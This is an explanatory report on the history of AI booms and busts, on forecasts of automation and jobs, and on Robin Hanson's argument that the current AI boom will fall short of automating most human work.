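# Will AI Keep Advancing in Booms, and Will One of Them Automate Most Human Work?

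## What an AI boom is, and how earlier ones turned out

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines to do things people otherwise do by thinking, such as translating a text or reading an X-ray. Since the field took shape in the mid-1950s, it has had several booms, in which machines gained new abilities quickly, governments and investors spent heavily, and influential people predicted that machines would soon take over much of human work. In the earlier booms, people kept doing most of the work. The current boom is larger than any before it, and forecasters disagree about how it will turn out. Some expect it to fall short as the others did. Some expect AI to matter about as much as software. Others expect progress to continue until machines can replace human labour, and still others think machines will get there only after another breakthrough.

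### The terms of the dispute

An *AI boom* is a period of several years in which AI capability, investment and expectations all rise much faster than before. A *bust*, which AI researchers often call an AI winter, is the fall in investment and expectations afterwards. The definition of a bust leaves out capability because programs that worked before a bust still work after it. Capability, investment and expectations can also rise at different times. Around 1960, expectations rose years before investment did, and in the mid-1980s investment grew faster than capability.

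Automation forecasters often confuse the *automation ceiling* with *adoption*. The ceiling is the share of all paid work that a generation of technology could do at competitive cost once fully adopted. Adoption is the spread of the technology through firms and households, which determines how much of the ceiling an economy reaches and when. If the ceiling is 30 percent of paid work and adoption is a third complete, machines are doing 10 percent of paid work. A forecaster who is right about the ceiling can therefore still be badly wrong about jobs ten years later by misjudging adoption.

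Even when people adopt a machine that takes over a task, it doesn't necessarily take over the whole job. Shops have sold robot vacuum cleaners since 2002, and vacuuming takes up a meaningful share of a housekeeper's hours. Yet economists at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that the number of maids and housekeepers fell by less than 0.3 percent between 2008 and 2018.

Three possible outcomes are in dispute. A *software-scale effect* is an economic effect about as large as that of the software industry, with people still doing most of the work. *Broad automation* means machines do most paid work across most occupations, including physical ones. *Human-level labour replacement* means machines can do every job at least as well and as cheaply as human workers. Because this last outcome is defined by what machines can do, it could happen some years before employers acted on it, whereas broad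 automation requires machines to have actually taken over the work.

Official statistics show roughly how large "software-scale" is. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment* series puts American business investment in software at $693 billion in 2024, about 2.4 percent of that year's GDP of just over $29 trillion. By the last quarter of 2025, the annual rate was $782 billion. Intellectual property products, the wider category that contains software, made up 5.7 percent of GDP in early 2026, according to the Bureau's *Shares of Gross Domestic Product* table, which sets a firm upper bound on software's share. These figures measure what businesses spend on software, not its value to users, so they probably understate its importance. They also show how an industry of this kind grows. Without adjusting for inflation, software investment rose from $10 billion in 1980 to $157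 billion in 2000, and it has fallen in only one year since 1959, by about 3 percent in 2002.

This report also uses some terms from economics and AI measurement. A *general-purpose technology* is one that most industries use, such as electricity, and its gains depend on further inventions and on reorganising work around it. Economists look for those gains in *total factor productivity* (TFP), which is output relative to the combined input of labour and capital. TFP rises when the same workers and machines produce more. The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily more of one input or task makes up for less of another. When it is below 1, the scarce one limits output, just as a restaurant with a hundred ovens and one cook serves few meals. *Lumpiness* is how far progress comes in a few large steps rather than many small ones. A *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how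 long a skilled person takes, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. A system with a 50 percent time horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

### The 1960s

Machine tools in factories had begun to follow stored instructions. An operator fed commands to one that drew attention, the Milwaukee-Matic, on long strips of punched paper tape; it was not computerised, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety* (2013). In laboratories, some programs played checkers and improved with practice, and others proved theorems in symbolic logic. Machine translation existed but was poor. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, judged in 1963 that a reader could perhaps get the general idea of a text from it.

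Some of the researchers closest to this work expected much more, and soon. Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, puts the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973. In a 1957 talk, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1962, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would be tackling all the hardest problems of science by 1978. But researchers disagreed about the pace of progress. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 percent said machines would reach adult human intelligence within 20 years, and 42 percent said it would take more than 50. Muehlhauser also found that later writers exaggerate the hype. The most extravagant quotation of the period, a 1970 promise in *Life* magazine of average human intelligence within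 three to eight years, was attributed to Marvin Minsky, who vehemently denied saying it.

People still repeat Simon's forecast that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do." They usually date it to his 1965 book, *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960. The forecast was very wrong about the automation ceiling.

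Simon did not, however, forecast mass unemployment. He argued that the division of work between people and machines would depend on comparative advantage, meaning which tasks a machine is *relatively* best at, not whether it could do them all. If a computer is a hundred times better than a clerk at arithmetic but only slightly better at calming an angry customer, then as long as computers are scarce, the firm does best to put the computer on the arithmetic and the clerk on the customer. Simon expected people to keep work that required flexibility in rough surroundings (he mentioned earth-moving equipment), problem-solving that nobody had reduced to a program, and face-to-face service.

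That part aged much better. In *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, Langlois (2002) judged that the essay's predictions about work "hold up remarkably well" and extended its argument. He wrote that as markets grow, machines take over tasks with a well-defined structure, while people move into tasks that need judgement or the ordinary human ability to see and move about. He based this partly on the limits of AI, but he also thought it would continue to make economic sense to build machines that do one narrow thing superbly. His conclusion depends on that assumption, which a cheap machine that does many things passably would undermine.

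Simon was also optimistic about pay. In his 1965 book, he showed that if capital gets cheaper relative to consumer goods, new technology will not lower wages for all workers and should raise the average wage. *An old result on automation and wages* (Digitopoly, 2019) notes that modern theorists had since derived the same result. In a letter to the *New York Review of Books*, Simon (1966) called automation a "bogeyman" and said people would do better to worry about poverty and nuclear weapons. He expected average income to double between 1986 and 2006.

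Others looked at the same machines and saw the end of employment. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of American intellectuals, argued in an open memorandum that "cybernation", the union of the computer with the self-regulating machine, gave almost unlimited output for less and less labour. The committee had figures:

- Output per hour had grown by more than 3.5 percent a year in 1961, 1962 and 1963, faster than the historical average.
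- Official unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5 percent through the decade so far, and the committee thought the true number of people wanting work was over 8 million, twice the official count.
- Of 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962, private industry had supplied only about 200,000 by its own efforts.
- A durable machine could cost as little as a third of one year's wages for the worker it replaced.

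From these the committee forecast that productivity would rise faster and that a permanent jobless class would form. It expected the private sector to create no significant number of new jobs in the coming years if cybernation proved as effective in services as many authorities anticipated.

President Lyndon Johnson set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress on 19 August 1964. Mitchell's *Automation and full employment* ties the appointment to the recession of 1960–61, which many people had blamed on the pace of technical change, and notes that federal stimulus had replaced austerity before the commission reported. Its report, *Technology and the American Economy*, went to the President and Congress in February 1966. The report's most quoted line is that technology eliminates jobs, not work. *Automation and Job Loss* (Conversable Economist, 2014) judged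 that this had proved true for the 1960s, but that whether it would stay true was controversial.

The committee was clearly wrong about the 1960s. Growth picked up, unemployment fell to 3.5 percent and, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics recounts, the issue faded. The committee had quoted the Secretary of Labor on "our economy of 69 million jobs"; the Bureau counted 163 million in 2019. (The two counts may not cover exactly the same jobs, and the population grew a lot, but the gap is far too large for either to matter.) The committee's evidence had been thin from the start, because three years of fast productivity growth right after a recession is normal in a recovery.

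The research boom ended separately, because demonstrations that worked on carefully simplified problems did not carry over to real ones. In 1966 an official US advisory committee found no machine translation of general scientific text and no immediate prospect of any, and the government cancelled all its funding for such projects. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book proving limits on what simple neural networks could do, and funding for neural networks then fell to almost nothing. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units. In 1973 a report by James Lighthill led the British government to end AI support at all but two universities, and at about the same time DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, cut back. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had attacked the field's methods as early as 1965,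 and fifty years later Muehlhauser judged his criticisms largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons.

Historians disagree about whether this was a winter for the whole field. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of it, thought the promise of applications kept total funding up, and he called 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". The funding at stake came mostly from governments and was small by later standards. All US business investment in software, AI or not, was $1.0 billion in 1966, had passed $3 billion by 1973, and kept growing through the winter. People kept using computers and automatic machine tools but stopped expecting computers to think soon.

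### The 1980s

Private money entered AI with expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules and apply them to individual cases. The first commercial success was XCON, originally named R1, which helped the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation configure customers' orders. By 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. By 1988 Digital had 40 expert systems in use. The chemical company DuPont had 100, with 500 more in development, and estimated that it was saving $10 million a year, or about $100,000 for each system in use. XCON was evidently unusually successful, and anyone who extrapolated from it would have expected far too much of other expert systems.

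Japan's government announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, in 1981. American companies formed a research consortium in response, and Britain's government restored the funding it had cut after the Lighthill report. According to the AI textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. US software investment in 1988 was $33 billion, so even at its height AI was a modest part of computing.

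Expectations were narrower than in the 1960s. Muehlhauser thinks the excitement was about useful, specialised products, and the forecasts he examined include only three individual predictions of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992. People still worried about jobs. Nilsson (1984), in *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income*, described two camps. One held that AI was not very different from the engineering that had raised productivity before, and the other expected it to reduce the need for human labour and so cause unemployment. In 1987, an expert panel on technology and employment took a position close to the first camp's. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported the panel's finding that American factories had lost workers partly because of weak adoption, as manufacturers took up new technology too slowly and lost ground to foreign competitors.

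Expert systems did not cause mass unemployment. In the late 1980s, economists noticed a widening gap in earnings, and the leading explanation was that microcomputers had reduced the demand for less skilled workers. Expert systems had little to do with the gap. It gave people a serious reason to worry about who gained from computers, but not about whether work would run out.

The term "AI winter" comes from researchers who saw the bust coming. At a panel in 1984, Drew McDermott warned colleagues that expectations were too high and might end in disaster. Minsky and Roger Schank were saying at about the same time that the programming techniques were some twenty years old and had merely become practical as computers got cheaper. If they were right, the boom was in investment and expectations much more than in capability. At an event recorded in the Computer History Museum's *Is Today's AI Boom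 Different?* (2025), Jerry Kaplan, who co-founded the expert-systems company Teknowledge, blamed the bust on technology that was not good enough to do what was promised. Another reason was that people had to write the rules by hand, so an expert system could cover only what a specialist could spell out, which excluded a great deal of skilled work. Japan's ten-year effort ended in the early 1990s without producing an intelligent computer.

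The bust did more damage to the term "AI" than to the programs. Companies kept using the technology but avoided the word, and the founders of Siri, the voice assistant that Apple later bought, pitched it as a "do engine". US software investment rose every year through the bust. Consumer tax packages, which may contain rule-based programs like those of the 1980s, are a lasting descendant and offer a small test of how such programs affect jobs. One writer on automation said the leading package did the work of hundreds of thousands of tax preparers. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that the dedicated tax preparer occupation never reached 100,000 jobs. It grew from 69,000 in 2000 to 96,000 in 2008, when tax software was already widely available, then slipped to 87,000 by 2018.

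### The 2010s

In this boom, machines learned to do things for which nobody could write the rules. Self-driving vehicles were successfully demonstrated in 2005. Deep learning followed, which trains neural networks with many layers on large collections of examples. This approach had lost its funding after 1969, but it now had far more data and much faster hardware. By 2015 computers had become much better at recognising images and speech and at translating between languages, and they were writing simple news stories. The pace often surprised even AI experts. Companies spent significantly more on research into self-driving vehicles and other AI after 2010.

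In a widely cited 2013 estimate, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University put 47 percent of US jobs at high risk of automation, "perhaps over the next decade or two". They labelled 70 occupations by hand, 30 as automatable and 40 as not, and used a statistical model to extend the labels to the others. Hanson (2015), an economist who had left physics for AI research during the 1980s wave, objected in *How To Survive a Robot Uprising* that Frey and Osborne called their own labels subjective and gave almost no justification for them. He counted the estimate as at least the third such alarm and did not think the figure was a reason to expect a catastrophe.

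The Bureau of Labor Statistics later checked the job forecasts more directly. Its economists went through widely cited works on automation, collected the occupations that the authors had held up as vulnerable, and compared what happened to them between 2008 and 2018 with what the Bureau had projected in advance. The results for some of them:

| Occupation | Projected change in jobs, 2008–18 | Actual change |
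|---|---|---|
| Interpreters and translators | +22.2% | +49.4% |
| Customer service representatives | +17.7% | +32.0% |
| Personal financial advisers | +30.1% | +30.4% |
| Fast food and counter workers | +13.7% | +29.7% |
| Freight, stock and material movers | −0.8% | +27.5% |
| Heavy truck drivers | +12.9% | +8.9% |
| Tax preparers | +2.9% | −9.7% |
| News analysts, reporters, journalists | −6.3% | −28.3% |
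| Computer programmers | −2.9% | −41.3% |
| Telemarketers | −11.1% | −50.9% |
| All the listed vulnerable occupations | +7.8% | +7.5% |
| All US occupations | +10.1% | +6.6% |

As a group, the supposedly threatened occupations grew slightly faster than employment as a whole. Growth was strongest, at 13.9 percent, in occupations where robots and AI were the main technological threat, such as truck driving and translation. Occupations that older computing had already affected, such as cashiers and telemarketers, grew only 2.7 percent. Several occupations shrank fast, but the Bureau mostly attributed this to other causes, citing offshoring for programmers, and do-not-call registries and caller ID for telemarketers.

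Radiology is the best-known case. Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of deep learning, was very pessimistic in 2016 about radiologists' prospects over the next five to ten years. The number of American radiologists treating patients grew from 28,444 in 2000 to 37,068 in 2019, nearly as fast as the number of physicians overall. Those counts end three years into Hinton's forecast, so they show only that no decline had begun by 2019.

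The Bureau's economists give several reasons why jobs held up even where machines did gain the skills in question. Automation can make a product cheaper and so raise demand for it, which they call a scale effect. Warehouse robots, for example, may help online shopping grow until warehouses need more workers in total. Employers also often rearrange a job around the tasks a machine cannot do. Finally, a single job title can cover many different tasks and kinds of work. Document review took up only about 4 percent of lawyers' billed hours, so software that sorts legal documents threatened less of their work than it seemed to. Some estimates of the jobs at risk from self-driving trucks counted three million drivers, but only 1.7 million drove heavy trucks, and some of those, such as cement truck drivers, did not make long highway runs.

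How much this counts against Frey and Osborne's estimate depends on what they were forecasting. The Bureau's economists read the 47 percent as a predicted fall in the number of jobs over twenty years, or roughly a quarter of jobs per decade. Only 15 percent of occupations, with 9 percent of all jobs, had shrunk that fast between 1999 and 2018, so the forecast required the whole labour market to shrink as fast as those occupations had. On that reading, the forecast was far wrong halfway through the period. But "at risk" can also mean that the technology could do the work, and job counts cannot refute that claim if adoption is slow or demand is growing. Hanson's objection to the hand-made labels applies on either reading. It seems fair to say that the figure was never good evidence of imminent job loss, and that nobody has shown how much work 2010s technology could have done at most.

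The Bureau's study also has limits. Its projections were close for the whole group but far off for individual occupations such as programmers and freight movers, so its forecasts of gradual change to 2029 deserve only moderate trust. Its record of actual employment ends in 2019. It describes AI that writes computer code as a tool whose output often fails or needs human repair, so its assessment applies only to the AI of the 2010s.

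### The start of the present boom

The 2010s boom did not end in a bust. Translation, speech recognition and image recognition stayed in everyday use, and researchers kept building larger neural networks and training them on more text. The resulting large language models could write, answer questions and program without a separate system for each task. They reached the public in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and expectations and investment rose sharply within months. US software investment rose from $601 billion in 2022 to an annual rate of $782 billion at the end of 2025, while the largest technology companies increased their spending on data centres much faster.

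## The view that booms recur and this one will also fall short

Robin Hanson, the economist who objected to Frey and Osborne's hand-made labels, expects the present boom to end much as the earlier ones did. He accepts that machines will eventually outdo people at nearly everything, but he doubts it will happen soon and thinks public excitement is poor evidence that it will. He once shared that excitement. Forecasts in the press drew him from physics into AI in 1984, and he spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA, according to his George Mason University staff page, *Robin D. Hanson*. By about 1986 he had become disillusioned with the research, though not yet with the forecasts, and wrote a parable about a kingdom that hunts for gold by driving bulldozers over whichever fields are easiest to reach. The king eventually cuts off the money, though according to a postscript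 the hills did contain gold and still do.

### Every thirty years or so

Hanson writes in *This Time Isn't Different* that booms like the one he joined have come every few decades for centuries. Each time, many people announced that machines would soon put everyone out of work, but machines kept displacing people at a slow and fairly steady rate. People in each boom also had reasons to think theirs was the exception. Hanson gives the example of the claim that AI now has cheaper hardware, better algorithms and more data, and replies that most earlier booms had those too.

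Robin Hanson gave the fullest version of the argument in the Future of Life Institute's *Robin Hanson on Predicting the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a podcast from the days of GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT. He argued that a small group of passionate people who know all the details will usually out-argue a large number of sceptics who have other things to do, so an outsider learns little from watching them debate. The outsider can instead check whether similar groups have made similar forecasts before. If five of them did and all were wrong, Hanson said, the chance that the current group is right is perhaps no more than one in five. He added that a one-in-five chance could still be worth attention.

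The argument depends on which booms Robin Hanson counts, and his lists differ. He gave one list to the research group AI Impacts in September 2019, in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. His later post *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow* gives another and matches the booms to the American stock market.

| Source | Booms or peaks that Hanson named |
|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 1930s, 1960s–70s, 1990s, and the boom then under way |
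| Future of Life Institute | 1910s, 1930s, 1960s, 1980s–90s, 2010s, with an earlier burst of worry in the 1820s |
| *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow* | Stock booms ending about 1929, 1973, 2000 and "soon" |

These dates don't fit a thirty-year rhythm well. The stock peaks are 44 and then 27 years apart. In the stock-market version, the boom Hanson joined in 1984 lasted until 2000, which puts the AI winter that followed expert systems in the middle of an upswing. The booms before the Second World War came before electronic computers were in use, so they were booms in worry about machines in general. Recent events also fit poorly. In the podcast, Hanson said he was near the end of the 2010s boom, or at least past its peak, but ChatGPT then set off something larger. Either that was a new boom that came about twenty years early, or the old one was continuing and he had called its peak too soon.

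Still, Hanson's conclusion doesn't require booms to come at regular intervals, only that there have been several and that none brought mass job loss. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for the chance of something that has not happened yet, gives 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* failures. The chance that the next boom brings mass job loss is 20 percent if we count three earlier booms, 14 percent if we count five, and about 8 percent if we count ten. So the history by itself is a decent reason to expect any particular boom to fall short, but it can't support near-certainty. Hanson has sometimes sounded much more confident than that. In the same podcast he put the chance of very fast AI progress at more than one in a thousand and said he was not sure how much more. Any estimate far below 8 percent has to rest on his other arguments.

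Assuming that every boom has the same chance of success is also a problem, because capability survives each bust and each boom starts from a higher level than the last. If a boom does eventually bring broad automation, every boom before it will have failed to do so. People would see a run of failures whether the chance of success had been very low every time or had been rising from almost nothing.

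Hanson answers the point about rising capability by treating each human job as having a threshold, which is how good machines must be before they displace the people doing it. If those thresholds are spread fairly evenly over many orders of magnitude, exponential progress in machines produces only a slow, steady loss of jobs. In an invented example, machine ability doubles every two years, so it grows tenfold in just under seven. If job thresholds are spread evenly over twenty factors of ten, machines displace 5 percent of jobs every seven years or so, and displacing them all takes more than 130 years. But if most thresholds are bunched within three factors of ten, machines displace hardly anyone for a long time and then nearly everyone within twenty years. Nobody has measured the spread. Hanson offered the even spread as a way to understand the slow pace so far, but that pace also fits the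 early part of a bunched one.

### Big pipes and small pipes

In *This AI Boom Will Also Bust* (2016), Hanson bases his objection to deep learning in particular on an analogy with plumbing. If someone invented a way to make every kind of pipe cheaper to build and maintain, the total benefit could be comparable to everything the world spends on pipes. But if the invention cost so much per metre that it only made sense for the largest pipes, it would produce dramatic demonstrations and media coverage, while the total gain would probably be modest, because most of the value of pipes is in the many small ones.

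Hanson thought deep learning suited only a small part of what businesses need from prediction. In his view, they get most of the value from simple methods applied to small, simple datasets, such as linear regression, which fits a straight line through past cases. Deep learning did best with very large datasets and needed scarce, expensive staff. Hanson had heard from people in the business that most firms asking for advanced machine learning really needed linear regression on cleaned-up data. The usual obstacles were data in the wrong form, departments unwilling to share it, and decisions for which a better prediction was not worth much. Managers who did not understand this were pushing subordinates to use the fashionable method. He expected that overuse to produce a net loss on average, possibly large enough to cancel the gains from the few big applications that worked.

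He also used the argument against Frey and Osborne's 47 percent estimate. If deep learning were about to take over that much work, he said, the prediction industry would soon be earning a substantial share of world income, and firms trying the method should already have been succeeding at an astonishing rate, but he was hearing the opposite. He accepted that self-driving vehicles might displace most drivers within a few decades, but said this would be within the historical range for job automation. Automation would clearly exceed that range only if another ten occupations as large as driving were automated in the same period, and even that would not automate half of all jobs in two decades.

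This was a reasonable description of deep learning in 2016, and the point about bad data still applies. But the analogy depends on the cost per metre, and large language models changed that. The developer gathers the data and pays for the training once, and a six-person firm with no data scientists can then type ordinary sentences to use the same model as a bank. That makes deep learning look much more like an invention for pipes of all sizes.

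Hanson addressed a version of this objection in *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*. He quoted Andrew McAfee, who studies technology and business, as expecting generative AI to spread faster than steam or electricity did, because it arrives over the internet and people can use it in plain language. Hanson replied that adding economic value takes much more than that, and that many who had tried had found it hard. He conceded that millions of people were paying about $10 a month for language models, but he was asking about something vastly larger, such as an effect visible in GDP growth or workforce participation, and he expected that to take decades. In his 2016 argument about pipes, he had said the technology suited few problems. Here he accepted that it is a general-purpose technology but said that such technologies take a long time to produce large economic gains. The newer argument is easier to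 defend, but it is about how quickly AI will be adopted and leaves open how much work AI could eventually automate.

### Why he expects no sudden leap

Hanson's argument also depends on progress not being lumpy, because a slow average pace would not rule out a sudden breakthrough. He gave AI Impacts an example in which human-level AI is on average 200 years away. If it depends on one discovery that could come at any time, the chance of it arriving in any given year, including next year, is 1 in 200, which Hanson agreed would be high enough to act on. If it instead depends on a great many small discoveries, it will take about 200 years, perhaps 10 percent more or less, and there is almost no chance of it arriving next year.

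He gives several kinds of evidence that progress comes mostly in small steps. Citations of research papers have much the same distribution in every academic field, and the few most-cited papers account for a relatively small fraction of the total. The speed and energy efficiency of each year's best locomotive improved fairly smoothly from about 1800 on. Most of the value of the tools that firms, workers and nations use comes from a large number of specialised ones, and he thinks intelligence is also a big collection of tools, none of them fully general. In the Future of Life Institute podcast he added that thousands of small improvements lie behind cheaper chips, and that particular algorithms have improved at about the same rate as hardware, probably because cheaper hardware lets people try more approaches. He accepted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, was a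 large single advance, but he didn't think it was out of line with those of the previous 70 years of computing.

The locomotives are better evidence than the citations. Citations measure how often researchers mention a paper, which may have little to do with how much the paper improved anything. Hanson noted that citations are distributed the same way in mathematics, which people think of as built on a few powerful results, and he allowed that lumpiness might vary between fields "in some more fundamental sense." If the distribution is the same in every field, it may reflect how academics tend to cite papers.

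Another of his examples seems to count against his view. When the interviewers asked what makes humans so different from chimpanzees, he said that the two brains have much the same architecture. Modest improvements in watching others, imitating them, controlling the hands and making distinct sounds took our ancestors past a threshold, after which they could accumulate culture. He uses this example to show that human intelligence doesn't come from a single brilliant design, but it also shows small improvements having an enormous and, by evolutionary standards, sudden effect. If AI has a similar threshold, such as being able to handle a whole job unsupervised, smooth progress in capability could still change the economy abruptly.

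Hanson's sense that the threshold is far away came from experienced researchers. In the 1960s, people thought a machine that could play chess could do anything, because they did not realize how many other kinds of problems there are. Someone with decades in the field can list the simplifications that made AlphaGo's problem tractable. In 2019 Hanson said he would be very surprised to find a researcher with broad experience who thought the field had almost reached that threshold, though finding one would be much less surprising in 2026.

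### From centuries to 60–90 years

Hanson gets his dates from a simple sum. Ask how far machines have come in the last 20 years and how far they still have to go, and assume that the pace stays the same:

*years to go = 20 × (distance left ÷ distance covered in the last 20 years)*

If the distance left is five times the distance covered, the rest would take a century. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, he said the five was only an illustration. His own estimate was several centuries.

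Somebody has to estimate the ratio, and he prefers to ask AI researchers about progress in their own speciality. Researchers who are asked when AI will arrive tend to say 40 or 50 years, but he told AI Impacts that he doesn't trust that answer, because people thinking about something abstract and distant rely on simple theories and forget the messy details. A researcher who has spent 20 years on one hard problem remembers the obstacles that remain. He also cited a survey in which people thought it would take about twice as long for most people to lose their jobs as for computers to be able to do nearly everything. He found this bothersome, because if computers can do everything more cheaply, then surely they will.

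Those answers may not conflict. The gap between them could be the time that adoption takes. Hanson expects adoption to take decades, so he has little reason to fault the respondents for expecting the same. His point about abstract questions may still be right, but the survey is weak evidence for it.

His estimates have come down over time, although they did not all measure the same thing. In 2012 he wrote that the method implied at least a century and perhaps a great many, and in 2019 AI Impacts summarised his view as at least a century, perhaps several, until human-level AI. The "several centuries" from the podcast referred to the time until computers and software earn as much as human workers do, which need not involve human-level AI. His later interview on another podcast, The Cognitive Revolution, has a chapter titled "Achieving full human level AI in the next 60-90 years." Under the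 formula, 60 to 90 years implies a ratio between 3 and 4.5, while 200 years implies a ratio of 10. The formula's inputs are supposed to change slowly, so a difference this large suggests that the ratio was never much more than a rough impression.

The assumption of a constant pace matters even more than the ratio. With a ratio of 5, machines arrive in 100 years at a constant pace. If the distance covered doubles in each 20-year period, they arrive in 35 years. If it halves each time, they never arrive, because all future progress adds up to only one more period like the last.

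Hanson wrote in *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow* that we will probably have transformative AI eventually, but perhaps not before falling population brings a pause in innovation. Fewer people means fewer inventors and smaller markets to pay for what they invent. His Cognitive Revolution interview has chapters on an innovation pause lasting several centuries and on losing technologies that depend on economies of scale. So the 60–90 years seem to depend on researchers finishing before the pause, and if they don't, the wait could be very long.

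Hanson seems to have become more worried about this recently. Info-Tech Research Group's *Robin Hanson* is an interview from about 2026, judging by his remark that *The Age of Em*, his book about a civilisation of computer-emulated human brains, came out ten years earlier. He still expects AI to dominate in the long run, as farmers replaced foragers and industrial societies replaced farmers. But he said that over the last few years he has come to fear and maybe even expect that the future in his book will take longer to arrive than he had hoped. His growing worry is unusual during the largest AI boom so far. It also assumes that the number of human researchers will keep setting the pace of research, which other forecasters reject.

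### What happened to 832 jobs

Hanson and Keller Scholl, then at the Pardee RAND Graduate School, also looked for an automation revolution in data about jobs. *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (Scholl and Hanson 2019) compares 1,505 expert reports on how automated a job was, covering 832 US job types between 1999 and 2019, with other features of the same jobs from O\*NET, a US government database that describes occupations. They reasoned that a revolution usually grows out of something smaller, so if a new kind of automation had begun to spread, it should have raised the level or pace of automation, changed which jobs were being automated, or affected pay and employment in those jobs.

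The study first examined what predicts how automated a job is. Pay and employment did, in the direction basic theory says they should, and so did two published measures of which jobs are vulnerable to future automation. Together these explained only about 15 percent of the variation between jobs. The 25 most useful O\*NET job features explained about 55 percent, and adding pay, employment and the vulnerability measures to them hardly improved the prediction. The strongest single predictor was whether the speed of equipment sets the pace of the work. Another strong predictor was how important it is to repeat the same tasks. Both are typical of the automation that factories have had for generations, which is some reason to suspect that the vulnerability measures were picking up the old kind too.

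Scholl and Hanson then looked for change, and found very little:

- The average reported level of automation did not change significantly in twenty years.
- The features that best predicted automation stayed the same.
- Jobs themselves had become more suitable for automation, by enough to raise the level by about a third of a standard deviation. Hanson suggested in *No Recent Automation Revolution* (2020) that this happened because machines had taken over neighbouring tasks.
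- When a job became more automated, its pay and employment did not change in any predictable direction. Of six estimates, only one was statistically significant, and it pointed to *more* employment.

They also noticed that pay and employment in a job tend to move together. This suggests changes in employers' demand for workers drive most of the movement, since a change in supply would push the two in opposite directions. These swings seemed weaker where automation had increased.

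The unchanged predictors are the most convincing of these results. In *Automation*, the post that announced the study, Hanson conceded that the experts' standards might have drifted. A workplace that seemed highly automated in 1999 might have seemed ordinary by 2019, so automation could have increased greatly without raising the scores. But a general drift in standards would lower all the scores together. It would not easily hide the shift from one kind of job to another that one would expect if machines had begun to take over work that needs judgement or language.

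The result for pay and employment is weaker. The study has fewer than two reports per job on average, so it can contain at most 673 before-and-after comparisons, many presumably between reports several years apart. Each compares one expert impression with another, and errors in both make a real relationship harder to detect. The result is stronger evidence against a large, general effect of automation on jobs than against a moderate one, and Hanson acknowledged possible effects in narrow categories, such as jobs that use robots. The abstract's conclusion that workers have "little to fear if such a revolution does come" doesn't follow, because twenty years without a revolution can't show what one would do to wages.

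The data also stopped three years before ChatGPT. On 5 May 2025, Hanson added a note to *No Recent Automation Revolution* saying Scholl had told him that five more years of data didn't change the results much. That would extend the record to about 2024 and include roughly the first two years of widespread language model use. But the note is one sentence without figures, and most systems that can do long tasks on their own came later.

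### His forecasts so far

Hanson has so far been right about jobs and mostly wrong about the boom. He ended his 2016 essay by saying that the boom "must soon bust" to the extent that it rested on hopes of remaking the economy. No bust came. That condition excuses him only a little, since the essay's title has no condition. He also forecast that deep learning would not remake the world economy within two decades. That forecast runs to 2036, and employment figures from the first ten years do not contradict it.

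*Another AI Winter?* (2019), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, reported that Hanson had predicted a 20 percent fall over the next year in the number of employees at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Hanson replied under a copy of the post on the forum LessWrong that he had made no such forecast. He said the organisers of a conference had asked each speaker for a topic the audience could forecast, and he had chosen this one because it could be settled within a year and was relevant to his talk. One commenter thought Hanson had implied a chance of at least 50 percent but could not recall him saying so. It seems fair not to count this among his forecasts.

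The blogger's forecasts make a useful comparison because the blogger took the idea of a bust seriously. The blogger agreed that many companies were looking into AI without knowing what to do with it, and guessed that this small bubble had already peaked. But the blogger also noted that Microsoft had just put $1 billion into OpenAI, which didn't fit any pattern the blogger knew. The blogger gave a 10 percent chance that AI would clearly decline over the next five years or so, 40 percent that it clearly would not, and 50 percent that the answer would be ambiguous. The blogger also offered to bet that AI researchers would spend more on computing in 2024 than in 2019. They spent vastly more, so looking at where the money was going worked better here than Hanson's reliance on the history of booms.

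Hanson's clearest loss was a bet with his colleague Alex Tabarrok that OpenAI's GPT models would bring in less than $1 billion from customers before 2025. *Will Robin Hanson win a bet* (2020), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus that drew 360 forecasters, resolved to "No." He had told the Future of Life Institute podcast that forecasters then gave him about even odds, and that whether customers would pay was the most direct test of whether the new systems were about to cause a big change. By that test he was wrong. He had also pointed out, correctly, that $1 billion is tiny in the world economy. It is about an eighth of one percent of what American businesses now spend on software each year. The loss showed that he had underestimated demand for language models, but it is little evidence against his view of the wider economy.

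His newest forecast of a bust is the word "soon" in his list of stock-market peaks. Because he gives no date, the forecast can't be proved wrong, however many years the market does well.

### What would change his mind

Hanson told AI Impacts that he would be influenced by evidence such as single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, or proof of an important architectural difference between human brains and those of other primates.

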